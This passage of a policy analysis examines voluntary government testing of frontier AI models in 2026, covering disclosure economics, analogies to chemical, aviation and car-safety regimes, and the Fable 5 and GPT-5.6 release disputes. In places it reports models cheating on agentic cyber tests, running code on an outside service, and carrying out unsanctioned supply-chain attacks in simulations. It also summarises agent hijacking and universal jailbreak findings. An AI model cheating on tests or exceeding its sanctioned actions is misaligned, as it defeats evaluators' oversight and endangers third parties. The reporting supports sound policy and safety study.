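There has been some follow-through. In early December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

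These dates are an improvement on the promises of 2023 because they set definite targets, such as having an auditor on 1 January. They are still voluntary, and they cover only the preparations for auditing. As Stan noted, no date binds the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited a model.

Companies also keep making less specific promises. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those backing the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten for developing AI responsibly. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles III hosted a meeting on the subject.

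### The unravelling argument

Economists have argued that voluntary disclosure can end up covering nearly everyone. Grossman (1981) developed the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) developed it separately in *Good News and Bad News*.

If sellers know how good their products are and can choose to prove it, but can't fake the proof, the seller with the best product has an obvious reason to prove it. Buyers would then assume that the other products are worse and offer less for them, which would give the best of the remaining sellers a reason to prove their product's quality too. This would repeat until only the worst seller had no reason to do so. Economists call this process unravelling. Applied to AI, it suggests that developers of safe models would volunteer for testing and customers would assume the worst about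 the others, who would soon have to volunteer too.

A little algebra shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, let buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and let proof cost the seller an amount c. If every seller above some level t provides proof, the silent ones lie between 0 and t, and buyers pay them t/2. The seller exactly at t gains nothing either way, so

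t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If proving quality is free, practically every seller does it. If proof costs 0.1, the worst 20% of sellers stay silent. If only half of buyers notice that a seller is silent, and the rest assume its product is average, worth 0.5, the silent share rises to 47% at the same cost. If every buyer notices, but quality affects the price only a quarter as much, the silent share is 80%.

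In the American programme, a company's participation is fairly visible. NIST announced the agreements, and journalists soon singled out Meta. But nobody publishes a list of the models each company submitted or kept back, so a customer may know that a company takes part without knowing whether CAISI ever saw the model it sells. The argument therefore applies more strongly to signing an agreement than to submitting a particular model.

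Even customers who knew that a model was untested might not know why. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling can stop if buyers think a silent seller may have nothing to disclose. The Next Web put CAISI's staff at fewer than 200, so testers may have had no time for a model, or no interest in it. These innocent explanations make it easier for a developer with a bad reason for skipping testing to keep quiet.

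The burden of taking part probably varies a lot. A large developer can spare engineers to set up a test, but a short delay may hurt it more when rivals are about to release their own models. The developer also has to trust the government with a version that has no safeguards, which would be very useful to a thief. A small company has fewer secrets worth stealing but fewer people to do the work.

There is little sign that ordinary buyers care much about government testing. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues published reports of their models' capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Only two companies had proof of government testing by the end of 2024, and more probably would have if customers had demanded it as strongly. The pressure on Meta in 2026 came mainly from officials. A bank choosing a model for its payment systems may well be more demanding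 than a student choosing a chatbot, but the unravelling argument holds only if there are enough buyers like the bank to affect a developer's income.

A more basic problem is that Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers reveal the quality of their products, whereas a developer that joins CAISI's programme reveals only that it joined. If the results stay confidential, a company with a dangerous model can sign up and look the same to customers as a company with a safe one. High participation is then weak evidence that customers are punishing silence, since companies may join because doing so reveals so little. The Next Web offers a more political explanation, that companies cooperate to head off legislation. Three of the five signed on the same day, soon after Mythos had alarmed the government, which fits that explanation better than gradual market pressure does.

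### Evidence from the chemical industry

Other industries have tried regulating themselves for much longer. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By the end of the decade, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But no outside body certified that they followed the codes, and members that ignored them faced no explicit penalties.

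King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They tracked the toxic emissions that American law required plants to report, covering about 3,600 plants owned by members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Because large plants and plants making dirty products emit more, they compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They also gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals.

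The companies that joined tended to pollute more than their peers. Emissions fell across the industry after the programme began, so members could point to real improvements, but they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can get the reputation of membership without doing the work.

The study can't completely rule out other explanations, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have faced problems that were harder to fix. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used statistical methods designed to deal with this self-selection, and its result was worse for the programme, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The trade association's successor later required members to get certification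 from outside auditors, so these studies describe an earlier version of the programme.

Responsible Care is a closer match for the September accord than for CAISI's testing. In both, companies promised to manage their own risks well, although the accord's signatories also promised to bring in auditors from the start. A company that hands a model to CAISI lets outsiders try to make it misbehave, which no chemical company had to allow under Responsible Care. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, so it is harder for one of them to rely on the others' good reputation without anyone noticing.

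If AI companies' promises were failing as the chemical industry's programme did, a researcher today would struggle to prove it. King and Lenox could show that the programme was failing only because a law required members and non-members alike to report their emissions in a standard form. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had to rely on whatever AI companies chose to publish.

### What willing developers provide

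Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that sceptics worry too much about companies staying away, since nearly all the leading American developers have joined. These developers have shared unreleased models and versions with the safeguards removed, which a hostile company would fight to withhold. A law could demand these as well, but a reluctant company could dispute in court what counts as a separate model, or supply one that technically complies but barely runs. Testers also depend on the developer's engineers to tell them how to get the best performance out of a model, and without that help a dangerous model can look harmless.

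This is a good reply to the claim that voluntary testing can't produce anything useful, but it is less convincing as a case against mandatory testing. Companies can cooperate with a test they aren't free to refuse. Listed companies, for example, are legally required to have financial audits, and they routinely show their auditors sensitive records.

It also leaves the decisions about individual models untouched. American frontier developers mostly do take part, so sceptics have better grounds for worrying about which models and versions those developers submit than about outright refusal. CAISI could reduce that worry without any new law by publishing, after each major release, whether it had tested the model, which version it tested and for how many days. Companies could still refuse a test, but their customers would know. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, of which 100 were dangerous,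 this disclosure recovered most of the benefit lost to selective submission, provided that customers or officials treated withheld models like flagged ones.

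## What a non-binding finding can change

When testers find a flaw in a model that a developer has handed over, the finding has no legal force, so it matters only if somebody decides to act on it. The developer may fix the flaw. Government departments may refuse to buy the model, and people who defend computer networks may prepare for attacks that use the model. Private customers and insurers may demand better terms, and legislators or journalists may put pressure on the company. They can act only if they learn the result, and usually only the developer is certain to.

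### Repairs by the developer

A developer can act on a finding even if it is kept secret from everyone else. The best-documented cases of developers acting on findings date from the summer of 2025.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

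CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. It tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, attackers needed sophisticated techniques, and developing these set off so many warnings that OpenAI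 would probably have banned the attackers. OpenAI doesn't say that all the vulnerabilities in GPT-5 were fixed before its release in August, though CEPA claims they were.

Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day, 12 September. It describes tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The two institutes tested several versions and found weaknesses both before and after deployment, some of which Anthropic patched. One weakness, a universal jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic was still using another of the institutes' jailbreaks to improve its defences when it published the account. The account gives no repair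 times.

The companies wrote both accounts, and there is little public evidence that the repairs worked. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies for details. That endorsement is some evidence, because CAISI knew what it had found. UK AISI's repeated rounds of testing also gave it a chance to check OpenAI's repairs. But neither OpenAI nor NIST names anyone who confirmed the one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent or mentions a check by a third party.

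A developer can fix everything testers report and still release a model that the testers expect to break again. According to a summary of OpenAI's disclosures by Penligent, a security vendor, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before the model's 2026 launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

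OpenAI explained why it went ahead in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model. The company argued that an attacker has to complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. It also expected the model to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. A regulator might have accepted this argument, but OpenAI made the decision itself, on the recommendation of its internal Safety Advisory Group.

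### The findings a developer would rather not act on

OpenAI had good reason to fix ChatGPT Agent quickly, because the flaws endangered its own customers and engineers could repair them in a day. It also responds quickly to people with no official standing. In June 2026, the security firm Zenity told OpenAI about a way to create a hidden agent that followed an attacker's instructions. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the problem within days, according to SecurityWeek. CAISI's main contribution in the ChatGPT Agent case was therefore probably its skill in finding the attack, since OpenAI needed little persuading to fix the flaws.

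A developer is less likely to act on a non-binding finding when doing so would delay a profitable release. The developer bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the harm from releasing the model may fall on other people. It will therefore tend to fix mainly the problems that are cheap to fix, and its record of fixes will make it look more responsive to findings than it is.

Suppose testers report 20 flaws. Eighteen are easy to fix and would each cause one unit of harm. The other two would take months of retraining to fix and would each cause 20 units. A developer that fixes only the first 18 can truthfully say it has fixed 90% of the flaws, but it has prevented only 18 of the 58 units of harm, or 31%.

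Nobody can do this calculation for an actual developer, because real flaws don't come with harm figures. But there is evidence that protection varies with how much companies choose to invest in it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker described needing about five hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' dedicated investment. Biology may well deserve the extra investment, since the worst outcomes there are so bad, but a customer who heard only about the biology result would overestimate the model's other safeguards.

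Some findings also have no quick fix. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on. To correct a tendency like this, a developer may have to retrain the model or restrict what it can do, then test it again.

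In UK AISI's agentic cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI published these results and released the model. Because GPT-5.5 was already on sale and had attempted to cheat slightly more often, the finding gave OpenAI little reason to hold back GPT-5.6. A result like this would be an argument for delay only if there were an agreed limit on cheating.

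Developers sometimes accept expensive delays. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* reported that OpenAI was holding back Astra after preliminary testing suggested that the model might reach the top tier of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework. This is good evidence against the view that a company will release anything it can sell. It is weaker evidence that government testers have influence, because OpenAI set the threshold itself. Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards better supports the case for the voluntary system, since the institutes' finding led to more than a patch, but Anthropic doesn't say that it delayed a product.

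The most convincing case would be a developer that was ready to release a model but waited after government testers advised against it. Neither company's 2025 account describes such a case, or a finding that the company rejected. These omissions prove little either way, because a company has no reason to publicize that it overruled a warning, and an institute that needs access to the next model also has a reason to keep quiet. Outsiders might also mistake a delay that testers caused for an ordinary schedule slip. Anthropic's suspension of access in June 2026, amid a dispute over how serious a jailbreak was, followed a government directive, so it doesn't show what advice alone can do.

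There is better evidence that products reached customers before testing had finished. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release, and the institutes found some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers after deployment. This isn't necessarily negligent. Some attacks become possible only when all the parts of a product run together, and OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before release. But customers are exposed to any flaws the testers haven't yet found, and a quick repair doesn't help those who have already been attacked.

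### People who can act without the developer

Government buyers, unlike most other customers, can act on a confidential result if the testers are allowed to share it with them. They need the result before they sign a contract, and it has to apply to the version on offer. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement will support evaluation during procurement for USAi, the agency's AI platform for federal staff. If officials turned down a model because of a bad result, its developer would lose sales without anyone having to pass a law. The effect on the developer would depend on how much of its income comes from government and whether a federal contract helps it win other customers.

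Buyers are probably also the main audience for CAISI's work on Chinese open-weight models, such as its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The Chinese developers may never act on a weakness found by an American agency, but an American company can still use the result when deciding which model to download.

Defenders can also act on a finding without the developer's agreement. UK AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and the model completed it in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone directed it to and it already had access. It also warned that its test networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. A hospital's network manager could read this in OpenAI's system card and decide to install better monitoring,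 without knowing any of the details an attacker would want. If the government had classified the result, its own security agencies could still have used it, but the hospital probably couldn't have. The trusted partners in Executive Order 14409 would have the model itself as well as a warning.

Private customers need to be able to compare products. A bank that reads about two repaired flaws in ChatGPT Agent doesn't learn whether a rival's agent has more flaws or fewer. The developer that let testers look hardest may seem the least safe, because it has the longest list of published problems. An insurer also has to set a price, so it would need to know how test results relate to its customers' actual losses.

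Legislators and journalists need a public result and some idea of what it means for people who don't work in AI. A finding can also reach policy through official guidance. A Federal Register notice of 8 January 2026 cited research by CAISI staff on agent hijacking when discussing the security risks of AI agents. The effect was modest because NIST, CAISI's own parent agency, issued the notice, but guidance can reach companies that never took part in the tests.

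### Crash investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has worked without binding powers for much longer. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other transport, works out the probable cause, and recommends changes that it can't order anyone to make.

Recipients eventually accept most NTSB safety recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rates vary so little that they are probably running totals rather than separate results for each year. In 2019 the NTSB reported that recipients had accepted more than 80% of the over 14,900 recommendations it had issued since its founding.

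According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 113 recommendations that year because the recipient had taken acceptable action and 12 because the recipient hadn't, a success rate of 90%. (Its website gives lower counts, 67 and nine, but almost the same rate.) The rate leaves out recommendations that were still open. At the end of the year, these included 197 to which federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had given responses that the board considered unacceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accounted for 60 of the 197 and the road safety regulator for 62.

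Cost also seems to affect whether a recommendation is adopted. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the NTSB traced the accident to a missing lock ring, which had allowed part of the flight controls to come apart. The manufacturer made a cheap fix by rewriting its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the component. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed its recommendation for this change and two related ones in April 2026. By contrast, *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center, found critical aviation improvements that had waited for years because of costs and competing priorities.

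The NTSB's influence rests partly on powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. Congress made it an independent agency. According to PolicyRisk, a reference wiki, it has legal powers to test wreckage, obtain flight recorders and impound evidence, and agencies that receive a recommendation must reply within 90 days. They can refuse a recommendation, but they must say so. The NTSB publishes its recommendations in a searchable database, and the law requires it to tell Congress which recommendations to federal transport agencies it has closed as failures. Its staff also keep following up with recipients. In 2025 they analysed 132 responses, held 62 meetings with recipients and followed up 138 times by email or phone.

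The NTSB also has two advantages that changing the institutes' rules wouldn't provide. It usually arrives after a disaster, when few people doubt that the danger is real, and aviation has a regulator with power over aircraft and airspace. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the board issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary was able to act on them immediately because of that power. An AI tester usually has to warn about something that hasn't happened yet, and those it warns would often lose money by acting on the warning.

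### Car safety ratings

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) is a closer match because it tests a car model before most of the crashes that model will be in. It awards each car up to five stars. The law doesn't require any stars, although every car it tests must already meet the legal minimum for sale.

Manufacturers were very hostile to Euro NCAP's ratings at first. According to an archived European Commission page, they claimed the standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Cars began earning four stars in July 1997, and the Renault Laguna earned five in 2001. The same page reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. It also reports that Euro NCAP, "together with key legislative provisions", significantly influenced car design.

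Manufacturers can't easily keep a bad car out of Euro NCAP's tests. According to its *Car safety testing*, the programme chooses which models to test and can buy them anonymously from dealers. Independent laboratories run the tests, using protocols that manufacturers can read in advance. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, so buyers can compare most of the market.

Autocar reported that Euro NCAP's ratings affect a car's sales and insurance group. Euro NCAP told the magazine that carmakers now choose a target rating early and try to launch in time to be tested under the rules they designed for. Supporters of voluntary AI testing would like non-binding tests to shape products and launch dates in the same way, but Euro NCAP needed a public score that customers understood and insurers used to have that influence.

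Ratings did much less for people outside the car. On the same archived page, the European Commission called the industry's response on pedestrian protection "very poor" and expected improvement only once new legislation took effect. Fewer than 7% of the cars tested had earned three stars for protecting pedestrians, and only one had earned four. This is probably because buyers will pay to protect themselves and their families, but not strangers.

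AI can harm both its users and other people. The ChatGPT Agent flaws threatened its users, so customers had a reason to care and OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them. If a model helps somebody attack a water company or make a biological weapon, the victims are mostly people who never bought it. Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, because strict ones sometimes block harmless requests. Informing buyers would therefore probably do more to reduce the risks that developers already want to fix than the ones that worry governments.

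Voluntary ratings left gaps even in protection for car occupants. *Europe's car safety framework needs 'overhaul'*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, found that only about half of new vehicles sold in 2013 had earned five stars in the tests of 2010 to 2013. It attributed this to over-reliance on a voluntary programme instead of regulatory standards.

### What the AI institutes could borrow

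| Feature | NTSB | Euro NCAP | CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can examine a product without the maker's consent | Yes, after an accident | Yes, once the car is on sale | Only once the model is public |
| Publishes results for named products | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Gives buyers a common score | No | Yes | No |
| Requires a reply to its findings | From federal agencies | No | No |
| Source of independence | Act of Congress | Chooses its own cars and uses independent laboratories | None in statute, and both belong to government |

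The institutes have one strength that the table leaves out. If the developer is willing, they can study prototypes, remove safeguards and ask for fixes before the public is exposed, while Euro NCAP tests finished cars and the NTSB mostly investigates accidents that have already happened. The ChatGPT Agent case also suggests that the institutes' expert staff can find attacks the developer has missed. The institutes therefore have the most influence when the developer would want to know about the flaw.

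Public replies to findings would be easier to produce than a common score while test methods are still changing so fast. The next round of voluntary agreements could ask each developer to state publicly, within 90 days, whether it had fixed each serious finding, reduced the risk in some other way or decided to do nothing, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. The developer could still release the model. Some would give evasive answers, and the NTSB's experience suggests that developers would most often refuse to act on findings that are expensive to fix. But anyone can look up the 197 responses that the NTSB classified as unacceptable, see which agency is responsible for each and ask it why, whereas nobody outside the companies and the institutes can yet do that for an AI developer that ignored a warning.

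## When a voluntary review works like a licence

In the summer of 2026, American officials twice kept leading AI models from the general public, although no statute required the developers to get permission to release them. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models days after their launch. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

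### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

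Anthropic also claimed it had "explicit approval" from the government to deploy Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* attributes much the same account to a person close to the company. The officials who spoke to Axios didn't directly deny it. They complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible, and that it had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. The second complaint is odd, because the order places no duties on developers, and officials didn't finish the testing framework it called for until August.

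The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. On 11 June, according to Axios, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to raise concerns. Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused, according to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials offered no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

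At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to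 other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. It was mainly Sacks and anonymous officials who presented the government's case to the public, and they gave far less technical detail. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing, though officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

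Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* credits CAISI with verifying that figure, but Anthropic's own post doesn't attribute it to CAISI. The post says separately that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has summarised CAISI's view fairly, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

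On 26 June Commerce allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

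### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

After OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick then phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to proceed until more agencies had signed off.

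On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had merely sent officials a list. News reports described a stronger government role. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) said that the government had approved the companies' participation, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance first.

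OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". But it wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the general release, which followed on 9 July. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent but didn't say what OpenAI had changed.

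A White House official denied that anyone had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is probably correct as a matter of law, since Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on Fable but not on GPT-5.6. But it is hard to reconcile with the reports of Lutnick's call. Lutnick himself had recently written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

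### Releases after July

As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have publicly repeated either intervention. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Anthropic had been keeping its Mythos models from the public since before the June order, so the restriction on Mythos 5.1 isn't evidence of government pressure. When OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August, it cited a threshold in its own risk framework.

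A lack of public orders could mean that officials have returned to ordinary voluntary testing, or that developers now settle objections before they announce a launch. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the White House has kept its finished framework secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers.

### Why the companies complied

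The June order didn't technically contradict Executive Order 14409, because that order's disclaimer of licensing covers only its own section on testing. Commerce relied on export control law, which lets it confidentially notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

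Using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Handing over a model's weights would fit that description fairly well, but ordinary customers receive only answers to prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and explained in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to every foreign national.

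Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as instructions for building an attack tool, might themselves be controlled technology. He considered the legal basis plausible on its face, and the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain.

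These doubts did little to protect Anthropic. It had filed to go public, and it pulled the models within hours. A court case would have taken much longer than the negotiations. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June, and Fable was back on sale eight days later.

OpenAI had watched this happen. Rough arithmetic suggests that a single order can influence a company that never receives one, even if officials don't threaten anyone. GPT-5.6's general release came 13 days after the open launch OpenAI had planned, while Fable was offline for about 18 days. If a day of withdrawal costs a developer as much as a day of delay, refusing a request to wait is worse than complying only when the chance of a Fable-style order is above 13/18, or 72%. But customers already depend on a model that is on sale, so withdrawing it probably costs more per day than launching it late. If it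 costs three times as much, complying is better whenever the chance of an order is above 13/54, or 24%.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, came close to threatening developers anyway. When a House committee asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). A developer can lawfully decline a voluntary process, but after that answer it would be risky to assume that declining has no consequences.

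The government is also a large customer. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute over military uses of the company's models. So when officials asked OpenAI to wait, it had reason to worry about federal contracts as well as export controls.

### The objection to an unwritten licence

Critics on the left and the right have called the result a de facto licensing system, in which companies need official permission in practice though no law requires it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed destined to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. The institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the June directive was the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, applied without published criteria or notice.

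Adam Conner makes this case at greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amounted to one, because the president's officials set the standard, chose who got early access and decided when the public could have a model. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to officials having that power without rules they can be held to.

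On this argument, an unwritten licence can be worse than either voluntary testing or a licensing statute. If testing were truly voluntary, a developer could refuse an unreasonable demand. Under a well-drafted statute it couldn't, but it could read the test in advance, receive reasons if it was denied a licence, and challenge them in court. In June 2026 Anthropic had neither kind of protection. It couldn't safely refuse, and according to the company the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Kessler testified that officials hadn't put the letter through an interagency review and didn't have to, although other departments do review ordinary applications for export licences.

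Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model but refuses the other party's, or that blocks one company's release while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Secrecy can also lead to milder unequal treatment without any bad intent, because companies that haven't seen the test can't prepare for it. Officials briefed a few invited companies on the framework, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they had largely left out open-source developers.

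Some critics overstate their case. Conner writes that the president acted without explicit authority from Congress, but Congress did authorise export controls, and the dispute is whether they cover online access to a model. Officials restricted Anthropic, a company they disliked, but they also delayed GPT-5.6, whose developer had far better relations with the administration. Axios observed that Anthropic was therefore no longer being singled out.

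### What the pressure achieved

The administration's defenders can reply that the pressure got results when no statute gave the government a better option. Within 18 days Anthropic had retrained a safeguard and CAISI had tested it. OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6 to further tests and made changes before the public could use it. Congress would have needed far longer to write a law, and both models were ready for sale in June.

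The Fable case also shows pressure working where voluntary arrangements are weakest, on flaws that the developer considers minor. Developers readily fix flaws they consider serious, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But Anthropic regarded Amazon's jailbreak as minor, and the source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first declined to act on it. If that is true, an ordinary non-binding report might not have changed anything.

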